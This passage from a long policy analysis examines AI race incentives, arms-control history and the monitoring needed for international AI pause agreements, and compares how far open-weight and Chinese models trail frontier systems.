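where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total final value. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule, it is only 0.25 percent. Impatience and each lab's neglect of the danger to the others account for 0.75 points of the racing hurdle, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

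The contest's part in the chance of catastrophe is harder to state as one number. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger from its own research, the contest explains only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds much more strongly to the prize.

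Reducing the prize from half to a quarter of the labs' final value cuts the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 8 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. Raising the prize to three-quarters increases the research share to the maximum of 95 percent. This supports the idea that a growing prize makes defection more attractive. It doesn't test the effect of cost, because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and they save no money by using less of it for research.

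In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and contributes a smaller share of the danger. If high costs forced some labs out, the rest would therefore slow down, contrary to the example in which a poor rival could no longer respond. This result depends on the assumption that each lab's contribution to the danger shrinks as the number of labs grows. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra lab may not make the others race harder, but the total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculates.

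If every lab in this model published all its findings immediately and the others could copy them instantly, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan notes that real releases are delayed and also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

One lab slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Even if all three labs promised to keep to the slower pace, each would gain by speeding up again. By the same reasoning, a voluntary accord that lets each lab set its own speed, like the one six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the labs.

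Gan's numbers describe one scenario and are not forecasts. He took the 18-month race, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and set the strength of the contest to match. That choice is the main reason the contest accounts for so much of the hurdle. He calculated the 69 months from this scenario. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would stretch it to 84.

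The conclusion about the contest depends more on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the gap, and the labs' neglect of the danger they pose to one another becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the labs would race past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but he argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

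Gan also fixes the share of computing power that labs use for safety at 5 percent and leaves out their income from customers. When he raises the safety share to 25 percent, racing labs respond by using all the remaining computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Counting customer income would give labs a reason to use less computing power for research, especially while demand exceeds supply. Ignoring the cost of chips probably distorts the result less, because labs with contracts like Anthropic's have to pay for most of their chips however fast they move.

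## What arms control shows about cheating and detection

A government that agrees to limit AI development has to worry that its rival will cheat, meaning defect in secret. States have had the same worry about arms control for a century, under treaties that varied widely in how well each side could monitor the other. Game theory gives a simple rule for how long cheating can go undetected before an agreement stops holding. The history of arms control fits this rule in places, but better detection could not have saved some of the treaties that collapsed.

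### How long a cheat can stay hidden

Suppose two states play a prisoner's dilemma in every period, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = −2. Each cooperates until it discovers that the other has defected, then defects in every later period. The discount factor δ measures how much next period's payoff counts compared with this period's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

If the victim takes L periods to discover the defection and respond, the cheat gets T for L periods and P in every period after that. This is worth as much to the cheat as a steady payoff of

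(1 − δ^L)T + δ^L·P.

An honest state gets R in every period. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, the fraction on the right is one-half. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, cooperation can be sustained with a lag of six periods but not seven. With T = 7, the fraction is two-thirds and the longest lag that allows cooperation is three periods.

| Temptation (T) | Fraction | Longest lag, δ = 0.8 | Longest lag, δ = 0.9 | Longest lag, δ = 0.95 |
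|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 13 | 0.83 | none | 1 | 3 |

The formula leaves out the victim's payoff, S, because it doesn't affect whether a state gains by cheating, but S does affect whether a state is willing to risk signing. The victim loses 5, the difference between R and S, in each period that cheating goes undetected, so a government that isn't sure how tempted its rival is may want much faster detection than the formula requires.

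The formula also assumes that both states prefer the agreement to open competition. If a government comes to value open competition (P) as much as the agreement (R), the fraction reaches 1 and no lag is short enough to keep that government in the agreement.

### Japan and the naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the tonnage of their battleship fleets and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Japan accepted three tons for every five that the Americans or British could have. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

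The naval treaties had no inspectors, but a battleship took three or four years to build, and foreign naval attachés could count the hulls. A ship's weight was easier to hide. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons when they were considerably heavier, and designed them to take larger guns later. Such cheating produced somewhat better cruisers but changed the balance between the fleets little.

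Japan weakened the naval limits mostly by leaving the treaty openly. It gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever made, behind screens that hid it. American intelligence badly underestimated the ship's size for years, but the United States knew that Japan had left, so it could build more too. In 1938 the remaining treaty members raised their limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons per battleship, and in 1940 Congress authorized expanding the navy by about 70 percent. Japan had a strong fleet for the first months of the Pacific war, after which American shipyards far outbuilt it.

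Better monitoring would not have kept Japan in the naval treaties. Its naval leaders had decided that the 5-to-3 ratio left the country insecure and humiliated, and they had come to prefer an open race (P) to mutual restraint (R).

### The secret Soviet germ program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it and secretly expanded its own program at about the same time. The full program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

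Other governments could see very little of the Soviet biological weapons program, because a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program existed in 1992.

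With one period per year, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, a lag of 14 years makes cheating worthwhile whenever T is above about 3.6, so even a small temptation is enough. The real punishment was also weaker than the one in the formula. The United States and Britain protested in private, and the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, didn't resume making them.

The Soviet Union gained little of use from its secret biological weapons program, since its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. When neither side can check whether the other is complying, a state that complies gets no credit for it, and its rival may cheat as much out of suspicion as for gain.

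### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will eventually disarm. According to *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a ban that offered other countries nothing. Several states that could have built a bomb within a few years objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the final text guaranteed them help with civilian nuclear energy.

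About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the protection that nuclear powers offer their allies. They also cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, so the help offered in return for restraint can make defection easier.

The IAEA bases its detection goals on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to notice within about a month if a bomb's worth of separated plutonium goes missing, and within about three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, which takes longer to use. But inspectors originally focused on sites that governments had declared. Iraq hid a large weapons program from them until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

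North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after other governments learned that something was wrong. Those governments tried negotiation, fuel aid and sanctions, but were unwilling to start a war that could have destroyed Seoul. North Korea gained a deterrent that its leaders evidently valued more than trade. L in the formula therefore has to run until a punishment takes effect, which may be long after detection.

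India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they didn't violate it by building nuclear weapons. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear suppliers responded by making assistance conditional on non-proliferation commitments, which Stafford and Trager say persuaded some other states to join the treaty. But in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their restrictions at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. A state considering defection could reasonably conclude that penalties on an important country don't last.

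### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, recalled that each side inspected the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. The two governments also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors are much better at determining how many warheads a missile carries.

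The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) notes that Russia stopped allowing inspections after it invaded Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. The United States withheld some of its own data in response. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but said it could no longer be sure.

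Small violations mattered little because neither side could gain much from them. Each country had enough warheads on submarines to destroy the other even after being attacked, and each could respond to a violation by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles. Experts quoted in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* expected that either could deploy hundreds more within a couple of years. By the formula, a treaty with so little temptation to cheat could survive a long detection lag.

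New START expired on February 5, 2026, even though Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year. Donald Trump made no formal reply to the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused because it had about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States had around 4,000 each. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss the limits under current conditions.

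In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An agreement between two leading states can fail because one of them fears the growth of a third state, even if neither has much to gain by cheating on the other.

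### What governments could see in AI

Like a battleship, a large AI data center is hard to hide, since it covers a wide area and can use as much electricity as a city. But outsiders can't easily tell what its chips are doing, just as they couldn't easily tell what work went on in a Soviet laboratory. The same chips can serve customers, test a system for safety or train a more powerful one. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms could restrain each other because each saw the other's progress, but governments can't assume they will see their rivals' progress. Illegal CFC-11 production went unexplained for about six years even though the gas could be measured all over the world, and a secret training run may leave no such trace.

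Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argued that arms control is rare because the access needed to prove compliance often also reveals military secrets. An inspector who can examine an AI training run might also learn how to copy the model or where to attack the data center.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which could prove specific claims about the chip's use without revealing anything else about it. A government could then show, for example, that a cluster had not trained a model above an agreed size. The scheme would need a design that rival states trusted, oversight of chip factories and a register of older chips without the processor. A government could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and install them in a secret data center.

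### If the winner ends the game

A player who cheats in a repeated game loses future cooperation. Skeptics of an AI pause object that the first state to build superintelligence might gain an irreversible lead, so its rivals' later refusal to cooperate would not matter. The Soviet Union could hide biological weapons for years without ending American power. But if a secret AI project could bring permanent dominance, and rivals took longer to detect it than the cheating state took to finish it, they would have no effective way to threaten that state.

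The objection does not apply to every game that might end. If there is a 5 percent chance each period that the game ends for reasons neither player controls, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.855. With T = 5, the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to four, so cooperation is harder but still possible. An ending that the cheater can bring about is more dangerous because it comes before the punishment.

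In that case, the chance of catching the cheat in time replaces the discount factor. Suppose a cheat that succeeds gets T for good, and one that its rival catches early enough gets P. If q is the chance of catching it in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the fraction from the repeated game. With R = 3 and P = 1, q must be at least 50 percent if T is 5, and 90 percent if T is 21. A bigger prize therefore requires better monitoring, and the monitoring must catch the cheating state before it has won. The required q stays below 100 percent as long as both states prefer the agreement to a race.

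Some replies dispute the size of T. The winner may lose control of its own system, and its lead might not be final, given Fearon's doubts about whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power. These arguments persuade only governments that share that assessment, but the monitoring requirement applies even to a government that expects to win safely and keep its lead.

### Gan's clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring a pause would need and finds that the amount changes during the pause. In the paper's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes work, it has to catch up with the leader's frozen systems before the leader notices and restarts. The response window is the time the leader has to notice and restart.

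At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. A follower normally advances partly by learning from the leader's discoveries, and in Gan's scenario this learning accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress. As the follower catches up to a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research.

The window then shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. As in Gan's model of racing labs, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but with far more computing power. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the beginning but too slow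 a year later.

The payoffs in the example are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. They are based on assumed values for survival, strategic control and development costs, and on an assumed risk of catastrophe of 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. The required chance of catching a cheat in time is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32 percent. If monitors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires a higher m to reach the same chance. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is its gain from a pause compared with a race.

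| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement fails after month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Monitors could still deter cheating after that date, but the countries would rather race than pay them. The visible gap between the two countries is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the growing danger.

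Several changes to the assumptions move the date.

| Change to the example | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
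| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. Verified safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises R, so each country has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. Slower growth in computing power would also help, although limiting new chips would reduce the income of every company that sells AI services.

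Countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would no longer depend on discoveries that had stopped. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could start an agreement. The United States now has much more computing power than China, which in this model gives a pause a better chance than if China closed the gap.

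At the required level of monitoring, cheating is unprofitable on average, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. This leaves the victim poorly protected against a government that miscalculates or likes to gamble. To reduce the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

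The dates depend heavily on the assumed risks. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his simulations, 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a full pause, the agreement can work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. If a full-speed race is much safer, the countries gain too little from a pause to justify monitoring, and the agreement fails almost immediately. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

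Gan also treats a follower that overtakes the frozen leader as having won. In his simulation, the leader would still reach the final stage first after its scheduled restart, so the window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The model covers one decision at a time and leaves out the prospect of renewing the agreement, which could make both countries more willing to keep it.

### Why an agreement that only verifies can hold

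A treaty could go beyond monitoring and require chips that block forbidden work, so that states couldn't simply quit. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement limited to monitoring can be more stable because states are free to leave it. A state that discovers a violation can resume its own work immediately, so the cheater gains only a short head start. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked.

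In their model, each side gets 1 if both keep the agreement, 1.5 for winning a race, and 0 for losing it or suffering a catastrophe. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, defecting first is worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. Fast verification should keep that chance much closer to 50 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent and the agreement becomes fragile.

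Aarne and Petrie concede that losing to a rival state would probably be better than a catastrophe, and that taking this into account would make defection more tempting. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in the first example falls from 74 to 61 percent. Verification would still be enough if it kept the contest nearly even, but there would be less room for delay.

They also answer the objection about a decisive lead. If verification works almost in real time, a cheat would have to win within hours to escape a response, which they consider implausible at present. This argument is convincing for registered chips that report continuously, but it does not cover a secret data center, where the cheat's head start depends on how long intelligence agencies take to find it.

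Even a stable agreement of this kind could end in a race. Both sides would still have all their chips, and if one defected, both could immediately use them for the work the agreement had forbidden. Chips that enforce rules would slow that race, though one side might already have learned to unlock them.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The NPT rewarded states for their restraint, and Stafford and Trager ask whether an AI leader could do the same. In their model, two states research AI, and each discovery brings benefits and may bring the breakthrough that decides the race. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. The laggard can stop its research in return for a share of the leader's older discoveries. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on.

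The leader can share its technology in exchange for the laggard agreeing to stop racing. The laggard then gets the technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems. The deal often works only if the gap between them is moderate. In one example, both accept when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it could easily win, and at a gap of three, the leader prefers not to share because it has little to fear.

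Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. If losing the race does less harm, the leader in the example is no longer worried enough to share anything, so it offers no deal, even though the laggard would accept one.

A leader that wants a laggard to stop racing can do better by sharing technology than by paying cash. If the leader pays the laggard to stop advancing, the gap grows until the laggard could no longer win, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and races while it still can. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays credible.

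In the model, some deals hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. This happens when accidents are common or severe, or when the breakthrough is probably far away, because the laggard then gains little by paying for research it could get free. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, and it shares one at fixed intervals instead of after each success.

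The laggard gives up a lot in exchange for the technology, because it concedes the breakthrough to its rival. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they faced several nuclear powers that balanced one another, and many had an ally's protection. China would concede superintelligence to the United States alone. There is also no good way to measure a unit of AI knowledge, and much of what makes a system useful to the laggard would also help it race.

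### Threatening a rival's projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring a race by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. This answers the end-of-game objection more directly, because rivals would sabotage a state's AI project before it reached superintelligence. If every leading state believes that its rivals would do this, none gains by getting close, and the states may prefer to negotiate limits.

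A threat of sabotage needs the same early detection as a treaty, but it can deter cheating with a lower chance of stopping the project if sabotage would leave the cheater worse off than a return to the race. With T = 5 and R = 3, a state must expect at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will stop a secret project to be deterred if failure leaves it with 1, but only a 40 percent chance if failure leaves it with 0. Since an attack could start a war, a state will carry out the threat only if it thinks waiting would be worse.

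Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these targets could respond with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that the 1981 attack delayed Iraq's existing work but strengthened its leaders' commitment to a bomb and pushed the program into secrecy. An attack on an AI project could likewise make later projects harder to find.

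Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder version in which each bloc could switch off many of the other's AI chips by withholding a digital license. They expect states to use this veto rarely, but think a laggard could bargain with it for a slower pace or a share of the technology. The leading state would have to install the switch in its own data centers before it knew what the laggard would demand.

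## Whether small actors can compete

The models of cheating and sabotage mostly involve two players with similar resources, but most states and companies have far less money and computing power than the leaders. How much these smaller actors matter depends on what they are trying to do. Reaching the frontier first takes a budget close to the largest in the world, but matching today's frontier a few years late takes much less, because any given AI capability becomes cheaper to build over time. Spoiling the result for everyone may take even less, if one careless or hostile act is enough. A small country can't stop global warming by cutting its own emissions, but it might be able to cool the planet against other countries' wishes.

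### Why followers catch up but rarely lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyzed who benefits as training becomes cheaper. In their model, a developer that spends i dollars on training gets a system with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as chips become cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

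Cheaper training lets more actors afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives every actor, including the leader, better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer reaching a new capability first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By the time the other two reach it, the same savings have let the large developer move well past it.

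Suppose a follower has 1 percent of the leader's budget, and a dollar spent on training buys E times as much each year as it did the year before. The follower can then match today's frontier after ln(100)/ln(E) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (E) | Years to reach today's frontier with 1% of the leader's budget | With 10% of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.1 |
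| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The leader also advances while the follower catches up. If efficiency triples each year, a follower with a fixed budget will reach today's frontier in 4.2 years. By then, the leader will be outspending it by about 3,900 to 1 if the leader's training budget grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues estimated. A follower whose budget grew as fast as the leader's would reach today's frontier in 2.3 years, but it would stay 2.3 years behind the leader.

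If the leaders paused, the follower would eventually catch up. How soon would depend on whether research into efficiency had also paused. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, if cheaper chips were the only remaining source of savings, a follower with 1 percent of the leader's budget would need about 13 years to catch up.

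A lead is worth little in a task that has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is hardly more useful. But a small lead can be worth a lot where whoever is slightly better wins, as in high-frequency trading. Military rivalry is more like trading, so a government may care about being a year behind even if its companies don't.

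### How fast training becomes cheaper

Estimates of the savings vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing power, and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It calls this method quite unreliable because there are few such cases. A follower with 1 percent of the leader's budget could therefore take anywhere from one year to more than six years to reach today's frontier.

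Very small developers may gain much less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better algorithms help most when a developer uses a lot of computing power. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, it puts the gain over a decade at perhaps 20-fold (about 1.35-fold per year), compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. But a run of that size is about two billion times smaller than GPT-4's, so the finding matters for hobbyists but not for a company with 1 percent of a frontier budget.

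In the same research, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for 72 percent of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could copy it. Followers can't count on future advances being published. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

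### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The most capable models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer. Few developers of closed models publish enough for outsiders to track their progress, so the capability gap between open and closed models is the best available measure of how far followers trail the leaders.

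Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

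Public tests probably make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. The comparison also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Some of the gap on private tests may be an error, because outside companies often host the open models for these tests and may run them badly.

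A lag measured in months doesn't show how far ahead the leader now is in capability. In June 2026, yaroslavvb noted in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

Even so, some followers have caught up much faster than the simple calculation implies. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150. If efficiency only tripled each year, a developer with an eleventh of the computing power would have needed 2.2 years to catch up. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the difference is probably too large for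 an error in that figure to explain alone. Moonshot could also learn from published research and from what leading models had already shown to be possible.

Almost all of the strongest open models come from China. A Stanford analysis summarized in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that more than a dozen Chinese organizations had published high-performance models. Only one open model from outside China, by the French company Mistral, made the top 25 on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Mistral can match the leaders on narrower tasks. In one part of a cybersecurity test, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied two OpenAI models with perfect scores, although closed models had a higher median score on most parts.

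A follower can also compete on price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money. A small developer can therefore support itself with models well behind the frontier, and may reduce the leaders' profits.

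Countries and companies that don't develop models can download other developers' models, but running a large one is expensive. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, studied this in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

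### Chips and copying

Chinese developers are small next to their American rivals, even though China is a leading state. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese developers have responded by designing models that need less computing power and renting American chips in other countries.

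In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to restrict this renting too. Its rule covers overseas data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* puts the threshold at the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centers already serving such companies must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue.

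Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to an unnamed person familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each new Moonshot model were four months behind the frontier on release, the company would be at most ten months behind before its next model on a six-month schedule, and up to 16 months behind on a one-year schedule.

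American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected copying by Chinese developers. According to The Business Times, stronger safeguards partly explain why the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5. Moonshot denies that copying explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told VOA that blocking copying would have a quicker effect than cutting off computing power, because developers use leading models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Cutting off computing power affects the large training runs that produce the next generation.

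Chinese chips can't yet match Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and that Chinese models' lag could grow to about nine months. But the researcher Sebastian Raschka found lags of mostly two to six months at release. In his comparison, summarized in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. The new restrictions are too recent to have had their full effect on either measure.

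Qian argues that China's other strengths don't make up for its shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese and American developers also train their models largely on the same public internet text.

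A follower can influence the race even if it has no chance of winning. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Qian doubts that any lead would make American officials comfortable with slowing down, because nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

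### When a capability can't be taken back

A developer that will never lead can still make a dangerous capability available to everyone. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the leaders' models and then spread as training becomes cheaper. The leaders can use that delay to prepare, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. By AISI's figures, the delay is now four to seven months for cyberattacks. Better models may help less against biological weapons, since a model that is good at designing a toxin may be easier to build than one that can find a cure.

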